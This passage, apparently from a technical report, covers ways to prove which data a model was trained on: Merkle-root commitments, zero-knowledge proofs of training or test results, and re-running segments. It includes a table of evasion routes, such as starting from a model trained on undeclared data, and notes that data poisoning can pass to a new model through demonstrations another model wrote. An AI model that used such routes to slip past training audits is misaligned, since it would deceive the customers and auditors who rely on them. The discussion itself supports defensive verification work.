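To connect a model to its dataset, Akgül and colleagues propose that the developer publish the Merkle root of the dataset before training. The proof of each training step then also shows that the examples used in that step belong to the dataset. They report 17 to 31 seconds per step, but these figures need independent confirmation because they don't give the model's name or size and they list the wrong authors for an earlier proof system.

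Proofs of full training are much further from practical use. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with only 10 million parameters. They consider this approach impractical for large language models and prove a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did. *zkLLMPoT* estimates that this proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on separate timings of the main operations. Such a proof could assure a customer that a spam filter works, but it would not identify the labels used to train it.

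### Ruling out undeclared data

A vendor that earns a fee whenever a developer uses its labels may want these methods to prove that the developer used them, while a customer worried about poisoning may want proof that the developer used nothing else, which is much harder to provide.

Repeating one segment of training that contains the labels may be enough to show that the developer used them, but showing that the developer used nothing else requires evidence for every step from the starting weights to the released model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives an example. A developer could first train on a private collection of web pages and then on the trust's data. Every step of the second stage would be genuine, so the trust also has to check that the starting weights were random.

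Fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, so even a complete proof of fine-tuning rules out undeclared data only during that stage, not during the earlier training. The table compares the methods in their stronger forms, which for zero-knowledge proofs means those that tie each example to a declared dataset.

| What the developer did | Signed statements | Re-running segments | Zero-knowledge proofs |
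|---|---|---|---|
| Added undeclared data throughout the run | Detected only if the developer cannot alter the pipeline | Very likely detected | Detected |
| Added a few records to one segment | Detected only if the developer cannot alter the pipeline | Detected if the verifier replays that segment exactly | Detected |
| Started from a model trained on undeclared data | Missed, unless that model has its own record | Missed, unless the declared start is random | Missed, unless the earlier training has its own proof |
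| Changed the weights after the last recorded step | Detected by the model's hash | Detected by the model's hash | Detected by the model's commitment |

The last row applies only to outsiders who have the released weights. Customers who use a model through a website don't receive the weights, so they would need separate evidence that the website runs the model described in the proof.

Undeclared data can also influence a model indirectly. Suppose a model trained on poisoned data wrote 10,000 of the declared demonstrations. A proof could correctly show that the new model learned only from the declared demonstrations. The new model could still acquire the first model's unwanted behaviour, much as the student models learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers. To find the source, an investigator would need the provenance of the demonstrations and a training record for the model that wrote them.
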